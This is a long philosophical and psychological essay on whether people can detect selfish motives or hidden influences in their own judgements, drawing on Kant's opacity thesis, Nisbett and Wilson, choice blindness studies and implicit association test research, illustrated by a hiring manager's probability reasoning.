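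Kant granted that most of our actions conform to duty, but he thought that anyone who looked closely at people's aims would keep finding self-interest, which he called "the dear self". He did not claim that all action is selfish, a claim that psychologists have since tried to test. He also held that our duties do not depend on how people actually behave, so reason demands honesty in friendship even if there has never yet been an honest friend.

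Eight years later, in *On the Common Saying* (1793), Kant replied to the philosopher Christian Garve, who had written that he could not see how anyone could become aware of having completely set aside his desire for happiness. Kant agreed that nobody can be certain of having done so, because, in Mary Gregor's translation, "the nonexistence of something", including a secret thought of advantage, "cannot be an object of experience".

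An example from the same essay illustrates his point. A man is holding money in trust for an owner who has died, and the heirs do not know about it and never will unless he tells them. His own family is destitute, while the heirs are rich and wasteful. Kant says that even a child of eight or nine would see that the man may not keep the money. Suppose he hands it over and then wonders about his motives. He might have hoped for a reward from the heirs, or for a reputation as an honest man, which Kant notes can be lucrative. He looks for such a thought and finds none. He has only failed to experience the thought, which is different from experiencing its absence.

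Taken alone, this point would count against every claim that something is absent. Nobody experiences the absence of bears either, but Stephens can infer it from the smooth snow around his cabin, because he can see all of the snow. Kant also gives a reason to think the mind is different. To be certain, the man would need a perfectly clear view of everything that imagination, habit and inclination had attached to his idea of duty, and we cannot demand that of anybody. If Kant is right, the man is like someone who can see only a little of the snow, so his failure to find a selfish thought is weak evidence that he had none.

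Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes two reasons in Kant why a person may not see her own motives. The first is a limit on what people can know. Kant thinks that introspection shows a person only how she appears to herself, just as her senses show her only how objects appear, so it cannot reach the ground of her maxims (the principles on which she acts). The second is self-deception. A person may fail to see a selfish motive because she would rather have a noble one.

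Ware illustrates self-deception with Oscar Wilde's Dorian Gray, who spares a girl a scandal and takes this as proof that he has reformed. When he looks at the portrait that records his sins, he realizes that he acted out of vanity, hypocrisy and curiosity. Until then, he had sincerely felt like a changed man and taken the feeling as evidence that he was one.

The limit on knowledge applies to everyone, however honest, and a person cannot overcome it by looking harder. Self-deception, by contrast, is selective. The manager is more likely to miss a motive she would be ashamed of than one she would find harmless or amusing, so her search may be least reliable for the motives that worry her most. Ware thinks self-deception is the greater threat to self-knowledge. Even a person who gives up on introspection and judges herself by her actions can interpret those actions in a flattering way.

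Someone can reject Kant's account of the self, and with it his version of the limit, and still worry about self-deception. She would also face a more ordinary limit, since she cannot repeat the same interview with someone who looks different.

### Acting well, acting badly and knowing which

Scholars disagree about how far Kant meant the opacity thesis to go. Anastasia Berg (2020), in *Kant on moral self-opacity*, denies that he thought we could never know the grounds of our actions. On her reading, acting from duty means acting with the moral law in mind and being conscious that it is determining one's will. If people could not be conscious of this, she argues, we could not understand how anyone acts from duty. She thinks opacity arises when people act badly, because they are then pursuing happiness, which is so indeterminate an end that they cannot clearly represent to themselves what they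 are doing.

The trustee would then know that he acted from duty, if he did. Halper, in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant’s Doctrine of Virtue* (2023), objects that Kant says the opposite. According to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, a person cannot see, in any deed, how much "pure moral content" there was in his disposition. Halper also argues that Berg confuses two kinds of awareness. The trustee can be fully conscious of the moral law, and feel respect for it, while he hands over the money, but it does not follow that he hands it over because of the law. Halper locates the opacity in the causal connection between someone's thought of the law and his action.

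This seems right. In the same way, the manager can know that she feels dislike without knowing what effect it had. The trustee was thinking of duty and the manager of the vague answers, but each may still have acted because of something else.

Berg's view would not help the manager much even if it were true of her. Suppose that everyone who judges an applicant purely on his merits knows that she has done so. The false-alarm rate f would then be zero. But if 240 of the 300 managers whom the likeness swayed still found nothing, the probability of an influence after an empty search would be 240 out of 940, or about 0.26, compared with 0.28 when f was 0.1. The manager wants to find out which group she belongs to, and the swayed managers who found nothing are just as sure as she is. This would still be a problem if, as Berg could say, an unswayed manager knows the truth, much as a person who is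 awake can know that she is awake although dreamers think they are awake too.

Halper defends nearly the opposite of Berg's position. He holds that only moral success is hidden and that people can know when they have failed. His first argument is that whenever Kant states the opacity thesis, he applies it to whether someone acted from duty, never to whether someone failed to. His second is that Kant thought genuinely moral action comes from a part of the self outside the world of experience, and that nobody can have a theory of how such a source produces an action in the world. Acting from greed doesn't raise this problem.

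Ware notices the same asymmetry in Kant and suggests an explanation in a footnote. Kant thinks everybody tends to inflate the moral value of what they do, so introspection fails them when they think they have found a good motive. He does not think their bad motives are hidden in the same way. As Ware says, this implies that nobody can act on a virtuous motive without knowing it. That is hard to believe, because a gruff man who clears the snow from his neighbour's path and insists he does it for the exercise might be kinder than he thinks.

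Halper's argument about causes does not apply to the manager either, because both of her possible motives belong to the ordinary world. But there is a simpler reason why a bad motive is easier to confirm than to exclude. The manager has to find only one other influence to show that her decision was not based purely on the applicant's merits. Ruling out the likeness, the one influence that happened to occur to her, would not show that merit alone decided it, because she would also have to rule out every other influence, including those she has never thought of.

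The asymmetry can also hold for a single suspected motive, if people rarely accuse themselves of it falsely. Suppose that eight in ten swayed managers miss the influence, and only one in a hundred unswayed managers reports one. Of the 300 managers whom the likeness swayed, 60 will find the influence, and seven of the other 700 will report one mistakenly. A manager who finds an influence should therefore raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.90 (60 out of 67), while one who finds none should lower it only to 0.26. A person who wants to think well of herself might have rates like these, because she would overlook many unflattering motives but probably have good reason to admit the ones she did.

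But over-scrupulous people may find an influence where there was none. If 140 of the 700 unswayed managers talked themselves into believing that the likeness had influenced them, 200 managers would report an influence, and only 60 of them would be right. The probability that a manager who found an influence had been swayed would again be 0.3, so her finding would be worthless as evidence. Ware mentions that Kant criticised the obsessive self-examination in the diaries of the mathematician Blaise Pascal and the poet Albrecht von Haller. Even someone who correctly finds a selfish thought has not shown that it had any effect. The trustee might remember thinking of the reward and still have handed over the money for another reason.

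Halper says only that failure can be known, and admits that people often make an effort to avoid knowing it. He discusses an example from Emer O'Hagan, in which a woman believes she has a duty to help others. She sees her colleague Ted trying to open his office door while balancing a load of books and a mug of coffee. If she helps him, she will miss the lift. It suddenly strikes her that she has no duty to Ted, who would never go out of his way for her. If she later searched for a selfish motive, she might find only this thought about what Ted deserves, which would look to her like a reason.

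### What the searcher can be sure of

Ware thinks Kant's theory of conscience identifies something about which people cannot deceive themselves. Kant called an erring conscience "an absurdity". As Ware reads him, a person can be wrong about what her duty is and about why she acted, but not about whether she has examined the matter. According to *An erring conscience is an absurdity* (2019), Kant came to regard conscience purely as a second-order capacity for knowing whether one has made such an examination, after a major shift in his views around 1790. Ware concludes that people can trust their awareness of having appraised their lives with due care, although they can never be certain that their hearts are good.

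It is doubtful that people can be sure they have examined themselves carefully. Ware argues that nobody can critically assess her duties without being conscious of doing so. That may show that the manager cannot be mistaken about whether she looked, but it does not show that she looked carefully, and Ware treats care as secondary to the basic awareness of having made an assessment. A woman who wanted to think well of herself could search for an hour, avoid the one memory that mattered, and sincerely believe that she had been thorough. Halper raises a related difficulty. If examining oneself carefully is a mark of good character, then a person who could be sure she had done so would have evidence of her good character, which Kant says is hidden from her.

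Even a perfectly careful search has limited value. The doctor in Wykstra and Perrine's example can be sure that he examined the needle closely and still not know whether it carries viruses. Likewise, the manager can't learn from being diligent how often diligent people miss such influences.

Kant said that when a person's conscience acquits him, he feels relief at having escaped condemnation but has no cause for joy. Halper points out that the acquittal does not prove that the person's motives were pure.

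### Certainty and probable belief

In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that experience can never establish "with complete certainty" that someone acted from duty alone. This is a weaker claim than the one readers sometimes attribute to him, that self-examination is useless. Wood's translation has "cannot be safely inferred" where Gregor's has "cannot be inferred with certainty", and Kant's German phrase, *mit Sicherheit*, allows either. Renz (2021) similarly describes his view as the claim that we can never know the causes of our actions completely and with certainty. In the reply to Garve, Kant applies the same standard to the pessimists. He says that perhaps nobody has ever done his duty without some selfish motive, but nobody can be certain that human nature makes doing so impossible.

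One can accept all of this and still believe that one's motives were probably good. Kant thought that people needed some such belief, because without any confidence in a better way of life they would find it hard to persevere in it. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, as Ware explains, he allows someone who has behaved steadily better over a long period to infer that his character has improved, though "only by way of conjecture". This evidence comes from his conduct, which other people could observe as well as he can.

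Kant also thought that a person could learn something from careful self-examination. The trustee may find no selfish motive for handing over the money, and may also find that he overcame strong motives for keeping it. Kant says that he can then become aware that he is striving to act from duty alone, and that this is enough for him to do his duty. Overcoming those motives is better evidence than finding no selfish one. The trustee remembers how badly his family needed the money and that he gave it up anyway, so a simple desire for money did not decide the matter. He may still have been moved by pride in his own honesty.

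The probability of a good motive therefore depends on the case, and Kant's low opinion of people matters here. Suppose that self-love secretly contributes to 80 per cent of apparently dutiful actions, and that people who look for it miss it eight times out of ten when it is present and think they have found it one time in ten when it is absent. After an empty search, the probability that self-love played a part would fall only from 0.80 to 0.78. Someone who thought that people were generally less selfish, or better at noticing when they were selfish, would reach a much more reassuring answer from the same search. Kant had no figures for how often people are selfish or how well they notice it, only his observation of human beings and of himself.

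## How often do people miss an influence on their own judgement?

Psychologists have tried to measure how often people miss an influence on their judgement, which Kant could only estimate. They can't directly observe what sways a judgement, so they usually expose a random selection of participants to an influence and compare their judgements with those of the rest. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the influence must have swayed at least some of the people exposed to it. The psychologists then ask the exposed participants what affected their judgement. The share of swayed participants who omit or deny the influence is an estimate of the miss rate.

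### A detergent, some stockings and an accent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several small experiments of this kind. In one, 81 male psychology students memorised word pairs and later named examples of various things, such as a detergent. The researchers expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to answer "Tide", and it did. Across eight such cues, the average share of students who gave the target answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent.

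When the researchers asked the students why they had given each answer, the students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall almost every pair. The miss rate for this open question was therefore close to 1. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect.

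Of every 20 students who gave a target answer after memorising its cue, about 10 would have given it anyway, and nobody can tell which 10, so we cannot conclude that the miss rate was two thirds. Nisbett and Wilson could only divide the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number influenced. For the eight target words, the result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. A result of 0 per cent means that every influenced student missed the influence. At 244 per cent, about 24 students would have reported an influence for every 10 who were influenced, so at least 14 of the 24 were wrong. Even a result of 100 per cent would not prove that the students were accurate, because those who reported an influence might not be those who had been influenced.

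In another study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

Some of these denials were probably true, since a few people would have picked the same pair wherever it lay. But the people whom position had influenced also denied it. The miss rate was close to 1 and there were hardly any false alarms, so a shopper's denial was almost no evidence about whether position had influenced her.

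Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Ben Newell and David Shanks raise a different doubt in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). Perhaps shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Position would then have mattered only because it set the order of comparison, and a shopper who said "this pair seemed better" would have given her real reason. But this doesn't support her denial that position affected her choice, because she might have chosen a different pair if the stockings had lain in a different order. The manager is asking about this sort of influence.

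In the study closest to her worry, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly, and half saw him behave coldly and distrustfully. Most who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general liking or dislike of someone affects judgements of their particular traits.

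Students in both groups firmly denied that their feelings about the teacher had affected these ratings. The researchers asked other students whether the accent and the other traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said yes, getting cause and effect backwards. The manager's belief that the vague answers turned her against the applicant could be wrong in the same way.

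These miss rates do not represent everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they picked badly, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. Even so, a miss rate near 1 for the position of stockings is little evidence of how often people miss influences in general.

### Answers that sound right

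Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked whether something influenced their judgement answer by considering whether it plausibly could have, not by inspecting the process that produced the judgement. The position of a pair of stockings seems an absurd reason to prefer it, so people deny that position influenced their choice.

People also report plausible influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. In a study of reactions to a film, 55 per cent of the students who had watched it with a power saw running outside said the noise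 had lowered at least one of their ratings, though it had no detectable effect. When the picture was out of focus, which also had no detectable effect, only 27 per cent made the same mistake.

The false-alarm rate can therefore be very high for influences that sound plausible. These percentages are only rough estimates of it, because a passage could affect some readers in one direction and others in the opposite direction without changing the average.

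Nancy Bellows and Nisbett tested the plausibility theory on a question much like the manager's. Women read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how each factor had influenced each judgement. Observers, who had not read any file, guessed how such factors would influence them.

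The readers were very accurate about what influenced their judgements of intelligence. The influences they reported had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. But the observers did just as well, with 0.98. For the other judgements, the readers' correlations were −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers were about equally inaccurate. Everybody knows that good grades make people seem intelligent, so readers could be right about that without any introspection. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose crediting people with awareness of an influence only if they describe it more accurately than observers who have a general description of the situation.

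Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticised this result in 1978, arguing that the experiments had hidden the influences from the people they tested. Each woman read only one version of the file, so she could not compare her reaction to it with her reaction to another. They also thought that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistical tests. Each correlation compared averages for only five factors, and an average can hide individuals who knew what had influenced them. When they reanalysed the data, they found clear evidence that people had some access to the causes of their judgements. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that comparing participants with observers is a confounded test, and that the participants may have responded to hints about what the experimenters wanted to hear. In a review ten years after the original article, Peter White argued that whether people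 introspect their mental processes is a different question from whether their causal reports are accurate.

Smith and Miller's point about hidden influences is a fair defence of the participants, but it gives the manager no reassurance, because the manager also met only one version of the applicant.

The plausibility theory also suggests that she may count one consideration twice. Suppose she arrived at her prior of 0.3 by asking how likely such a resemblance is to sway somebody like her. If she then searches inward by asking the same question again, and feels that the answer is "not very", she has learned nothing new and should stay at 0.3.

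### When the psychologist finds nothing

A psychologist who concludes that people were unaware of an influence has also looked for something, in this case awareness, and failed to find it. His questions have their own miss rate, the probability that a person who knows what influenced her does not say so.

A researcher can also be wrong about which people were influenced. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment in which Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people electric shocks of increasing strength. Some participants first took a dummy pill and were told it would cause palpitations, trembling and other symptoms that shocks cause. They tolerated four times as much current as people who had no pill to blame for the symptoms, yet only 3 of 12 said that they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A commenter on *The limits of introspection*, a LessWrong essay that retells these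 studies, asked whether those three might have been the only people affected, which would mean that nobody had missed an influence.

If the other nine had behaved exactly like the comparison group, the three who said the pill affected them would have had to take, on average, thirteen times as much current as that group to produce a fourfold difference. That is hard to believe. But the pill might well have affected only six of the twelve, including those three. The miss rate would then be 0.5, compared with 0.75 if the pill had affected all twelve.

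People who seem unaware of an influence can also turn out to report it when asked better questions. In experiments from the 1950s, people said whatever words came to mind while the experimenter murmured "uh huh" or "good" after each word of a certain kind, such as a plural noun. They began to say more plural nouns, and early researchers reported that the participants did not know why. Later researchers questioned people at greater length and found that everyone who had learned to say more of these words knew that the words drew the experimenter's response. Others replied that the long questioning had put the idea into people's heads. This dispute is difficult to settle because more thorough questioning can both uncover awareness that brief questions miss and produce false reports of it.

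Newell and Shanks argue that many claims of unconscious influence rest on poor questions. They say that a test of awareness should be reliable, cover the information that guided the decision, be given as soon as possible after the decision, and be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows. One of their examples is a gambling game in which players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Researchers who asked broad questions concluded that players began to avoid the bad decks before they knew which ones were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players in detail what they expected from each deck, and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better.

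Small samples make the problem worse. Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks (2016), in *Underpowered Samples, False Negatives, and Unconscious Learning*, reviewed 73 studies of a task in which people look for a target among other shapes and find it faster when a layout is repeated. Researchers usually tested afterwards whether participants could recognise the repeated layouts. Most of these tests were not statistically significant, and researchers took this as evidence that participants had learned the layouts unconsciously. But the pooled results showed that participants recognised the layouts better than chance, by about 0.31 standard deviations, an effect that a small study will usually miss. The original researchers had treated a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, the same mistake that Pawel and colleagues found in cancer biology.

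The criticism is stronger against the claim that people know nothing about what influences them than against the claim that they often miss influences. A group can do slightly better than chance even if most of its members can tell very little about what influenced them, and a person who can tell so little would still often search and find nothing. The complaint about vague questions also doesn't apply to the stockings study, because the interviewers named the real cause and people still denied it.

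### Defending a face they had rejected

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a conjuring trick to test people's explanations of their choices. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph, usually the chosen one, and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs, so the participant received the face they had rejected.

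People noticed 13 per cent of the swaps immediately. The researchers then gave them several chances to say that something had been odd. They counted these later detections too, but excluded every trial after a person's first detection because that person would then have been suspicious. By this measure, people missed about 80 per cent of the swaps. They still missed 72 per cent when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked before choosing. In most of the swapped trials, people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

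The explanations people gave for swapped faces were about as confident and detailed as those they gave for faces they had actually chosen. The manager's account of the vague answers may be equally confident and detailed, but that does not show that those answers were the reason for her decision.

The British Psychological Society reports that interviews with the participants afterwards led Petter Johansson, who headed the study, to reject the idea that some had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. People also miss swaps of things other than faces. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, reports that people detected no more than a third of swaps when they judged the taste or smell of consumer goods.

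These results don't justify giving the manager a miss rate of 0.8. The participants failed to notice that they were holding the wrong photograph, which is different from failing to notice what caused their choice. Someone might forget a stranger's face within seconds and still have known, when she chose it, that she liked the smile. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people who had reached the face they wanted through an incorrect action very confidently rejected it as the wrong one.

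In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested whether people would notice more swaps if somebody helped them to remember how they had chosen. They repeated the experiment with 30 students of management or engineering, giving each student three swapped photographs. For two of the photographs, the experimenter showed the student the photograph immediately and asked why she had chosen it, much as Johansson's team had done.

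For the other swap, the experimenter put the photograph face down and began a guided interview that lasted 17 to 45 minutes. He asked the student to return in memory to the moment she first saw the two faces, and to hear his question again. He took her through the choice step by step, asking what she had looked at first, what happened next, and how she knew she had decided. Whenever she drifted into general remarks or justifications, he brought her back to that particular choice. He never asked why she had made it, because the researchers believe that this question leads people to justify themselves. She turned the photograph over only at the end.

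Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after an interview and 16 of 48 without one, so the interview cut the miss rate from 0.67 to 0.20. These counts include students who identified the swapped photograph only after the experimenter revealed the trick, some of whom may have been guessing. If we count only immediate detections and cases in which a student spontaneously and clearly identified the photograph around the time of the revelation, the figures are 17 of 25 and 9 of 48, a wider gap.

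If the manager could reduce her own miss rate as much, an empty search would be considerably stronger evidence that nothing had influenced her. With a prior of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, cutting her miss rate from 0.67 to 0.20 would lower the probability of an influence after an empty search from 0.24 to 0.09. Half an hour of questions might also persuade people of influences that were never there. But even if half of the unswayed managers imagined one, finding nothing after the interview would still lower the probability from 0.3 to 0.15.

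The study may not support so large an improvement. The interviewer knew which photographs he had swapped. Petitmengin and her colleagues reply that he said nothing about the faces. That is a good answer to the worry that he described the right one, but his manner could still have led students to expect a surprise. The sample was also small, and the number of swapped trials differs slightly between the methods and the results.

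The interview could also have helped a student to recognise the face she had chosen without giving her any better idea of why she had preferred it. With an interview, she spent up to 45 minutes recalling that face before she saw the wrong one. Without an interview, she saw the wrong face within seconds, and it may have interfered with her memory of the one she had chosen. The swap tested only whether students remembered the face. During the interviews they described their choices in far more detail, and one said that she had imagined how a woman would react if she said hello to her, but nobody could check whether such descriptions were true.

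The study still gives a good reason not to assign introspection a single miss rate. The same students, looking back on the same kind of choice, missed far more when the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked them why than they did in the interview. The manager's search was more like the photograph condition, because she went over the afternoon by herself and asked whether a particular explanation seemed true.

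### Choosing a home or a film

The experiments so far mostly concern influences that people had little reason to notice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate comparisons, and their results were much more favourable to introspection. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or two films, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers estimated each person's actual weights by finding the ones that best accounted for their choices.

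In the two studies of homes, the correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. For films it was 0.57. About half of the people in the housing studies had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and only three of the scientists guessed as high as 0.80.

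Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out how that person had chosen. The participants were not paid for accuracy, but they were still more accurate about themselves, with correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness. They may have done so by introspection, though the researchers admit that the participants might instead have used private knowledge of their habits or memories of past choices.

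People knew less about how they had combined the features, for instance whether they had weighed several or relied on one. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. So people had some knowledge of their method, but most got at least part of it wrong.

A correlation of 0.80 does not mean that participants missed 20% of the influences on their choices. Someone could report the weights of eight features almost perfectly and overlook a small influence from the ninth. More importantly for the manager, the researchers' models included only the features in the table. If participants had a slight preference for whichever home appeared on the right, the study would not have shown whether they knew. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas the manager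 had no such warning when assessing a man's answers that afternoon. The researchers point out, too, that people may be less willing to notice or admit a social bias than a preference for large kitchens.

Participants' accuracy also varied greatly, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers used questionnaires to measure how much participants reflected on themselves and how much insight they felt they had, but the scores did not predict accuracy. So the manager who was 90 per cent sure she was one of the perceptive people needs better evidence than her own sense of being perceptive.

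Adam Morris, the lead researcher, suggests in a separate article, *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), that people may overlook events in their own minds because they are attending to something else. He compares this to an experiment in which about half of the people counting passes in a basketball video failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, are more pessimistic. They hold that much of the mind remains inaccessible however much people introspect.

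Morris hypothesises that people could learn to notice some of the influences they now miss, but this still needs testing. Even if he is right, this would help the manager more with her next interview than with her last one. She can watch for a flash of irritation when the next applicant walks in, but she may have no memory of an earlier one that she didn't notice at the time.

### What people tend to notice and what they overlook

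Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right about a cause that is both noticeable and plausible. If a stranger walks up to someone, hits him and leaves, the victim will know why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to be right when they have learned explicit rules for judging. A university admissions officer can say roughly how much weight he gives to different parts of an application, and a mechanic can say what made her suspect the ignition. In studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, the weights people reported differed seriously from the weights they used, but almost all the studies found some agreement between the two. Morris and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their participants could see every feature in a table and had good reason to care about most of them.

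People should miss an influence much more often when it seems too trivial or strange to count as a reason. Such influences include the order in which people see things, where those things are placed, and what they have just been compared with. An interviewer who has just seen a brilliant applicant may mark the next one down and attribute the low mark entirely to that applicant's answers. Nisbett and Wilson also predict that people will overlook the influence of things that did not happen. Someone might seem cold because he never smiled, but a clumsy remark is easier to remember than a missing smile. Tone of voice, posture and gaze are also easy to overlook, because people have few words for them and often explain their opinions by recalling what somebody said. People should miss all these influences more often when they are asked about a judgement long after making it. These predictions are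 partly speculative, and Nisbett and Wilson have direct measurements for only a few of them.

If the manager asks whether she rejected the applicant because he lacked a required licence, she can put considerable trust in her answer. It is harder for her to tell whether his likeness to her former colleague influenced her, because the likeness was in his face and way of talking, she did not mean to assess it, and she did not ask herself about it until seven hours later. She did eventually think of it, whereas the shoppers never thought of the position of the stockings. But a manager who prides herself on being fair will probably find it implausible that the likeness influenced her, whether or not it did.

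## Can people detect their own implicit associations?

Someone who can't tell what caused her judgement may still be able to identify possible causes. Suppose the applicant spoke with a drawl, as the manager's former colleague did. The manager can ask herself whether a drawl makes her think of unreliability. If it doesn't, she can rule out that association as a cause without working out what did cause her judgement.

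Psychologists call such a link an implicit association when they measure it by people's speed or errors in a task rather than by asking them. Many used to think that people could not find these associations by introspection, as Greenwald and Banaji's definition implies. *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* (2025) still describes implicit associations as mostly inaccessible to the people who have them. If that is right, the manager's failure to find one by introspection would not be evidence that there is none.

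One argument for this view was that people's scores on these tasks often correlate only weakly with their answers to questionnaires. But the manager might notice that a drawl puts her off, decide that this is silly, and sincerely answer that men with drawls are as reliable as anyone else. Her score and her answer would then differ even though she knew about the association. The correlation also depends heavily on the topic. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) cites values from 0.07 to 0.70, with the highest for attitudes to Democrats and Republicans.

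### How the test works

Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in 1998. Participants sort words and pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. *Tell Me Your Biases* (Gödderz, 2023) describes a seven-block version that compares reactions to Black and White people.

In the first block, the participant sorts 20 words, pressing one key for good words and the other for bad ones. In the second, she sorts 20 photographs of faces as Black or White. The third and fourth blocks, of 20 and 40 trials, mix words and faces. She might press the left key for White faces and good words, and the right key for Black faces and bad words. In the fifth block, the two groups of faces swap keys, and she practises the new arrangement for 40 trials. The last two blocks mix words and faces again, but Black faces now share a key with good words and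 White faces with bad ones. Other participants do the two pairings in the opposite order. Whenever someone presses the wrong key, a red X appears, and the timer keeps running until she presses the correct one.

The score, called D, is the difference between her average times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of her times. Researchers calculate this separately for the shorter and longer mixed blocks, then average the results. If she averages 700 milliseconds when White faces share a key with good words and 850 when Black faces do, with a standard deviation of 300, her D is 0.5. By the usual conventions, she would read that she has a "moderate" automatic preference for White over Black people. A score up to 0.15 in either direction counts as little or no preference, and one of 0.65 or more as a strong preference.

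D therefore measures how much easier someone finds one pairing than the other. It compares two groups, so someone who likes both or neither could score zero. It also doesn't show whether the person agrees with the association. Her speed depends partly on skills unrelated to race, such as switching between tasks.

### Predicting one's own score

Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014) tested the claim that people can't detect these associations by asking students to predict their results on five IATs. Three compared White people with Black, Asian or Latino people, one compared celebrities with ordinary people, and one compared children with adults. Before each test, the students looked at photographs of the two groups, paid attention to their gut reactions, and marked on a scale which group the test would show they preferred and how strongly.

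*Awareness and Calibration* reports a median correlation of 0.65 between a student's five predictions and her five scores. The predictions should have been unrelated to the scores if the students had no access to their associations and no other way of guessing them. The students predicted their scores about equally well whether the researchers described the tests as measuring their true attitudes or as measuring associations they had picked up from their culture.

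Gödderz, Hahn and Zahra Rahmani Azad later pooled 17 replications and found a lower average within-person correlation of 0.44. Random error in a short test makes predictions look less accurate than they are, and *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited*, the published version of that analysis, gives an average of 0.56 after correcting for this error. The corrected figure was 0.61 in laboratory studies but 0.37 online. Hahn had conducted or closely supervised all 17 studies, so they are not independent confirmation of his result.

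The correlation between persons was much lower, at 0.22. To calculate it, the researchers checked, for each test, whether people who predicted higher scores than others also got higher scores. Suppose Ann scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three tests and Ben scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Both predict "none", "slight" and "moderate", in that order. Each has correctly predicted the order of their own scores, so the correlation within each person is perfect. But because they made the same three predictions, the predictions don't show that Ben's preferences are much stronger than Ann's.

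Gödderz argues that this happens because people can sense their own reactions but don't know what other people's are like. Ben has never felt Ann's reactions, so he can't know that the reaction he calls slight is strong compared with hers. If Gödderz is right, the low correlation between persons reflects differences in how people use the labels and isn't evidence that they are unaware of their associations.

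This is a reason to trust introspection, but it is a weaker reason when someone looks for a bias and finds none. When the manager says that a drawl means nothing to her, she is claiming that a reaction is absent or negligible, rather than ranking it against others. Ben made that kind of claim and was wrong. He correctly ranked his weakest preference last but called it "none", although a score of 0.5 counts as moderate. Hahn's participants also tended to predict too little bias. They expected other participants to show much more bias than they would themselves, which cannot have been true on average. Someone who reports a weaker reaction to one group than to another deserves more trust than someone who reports no reaction at all.

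### Looking inward or making a good guess

People could also predict their scores without looking inward. If nearly everyone in a country finds it easier to pair good words with one group than with another, a student who knows this can guess her own results. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same problem about people's reports of what caused their behavior, asking whether observers could identify the causes just as well.

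In a rough test using the 17 replications, the researchers compared each person's scores with that person's own predictions and with those a randomly chosen other participant had made about himself or herself. The correlation was 0.44 for people's own predictions and 0.33 for the other participant's. Much of people's success therefore came from patterns they shared with others, but their own predictions still added something after the researchers accounted for the other participant's. Rahmani Azad, Gödderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found the same for associations between gender and various traits.

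People weren't simply repeating their considered opinions either. Their ratings of how warmly they felt towards each group had a correlation of only 0.23 with their scores. Once the researchers knew someone's predictions, also knowing her ratings didn't help them estimate her scores.

Adam Morris, who led the study of people choosing homes, and Benedek Kurdi ran a large follow-up (2023). People could again predict their scores, on a much wider range of topics and on a second kind of implicit measure. But Morris and Kurdi pointed out that people might infer their scores from the great deal they know about themselves and about familiar groups.

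They then worked with David Melnikoff to study attitudes they had created in the laboratory, so that participants would have no such knowledge to draw on. *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* reports data from 4,448 people. Participants' predictions were either inaccurate or accurate only for people whose implicit and explicit attitudes agreed.

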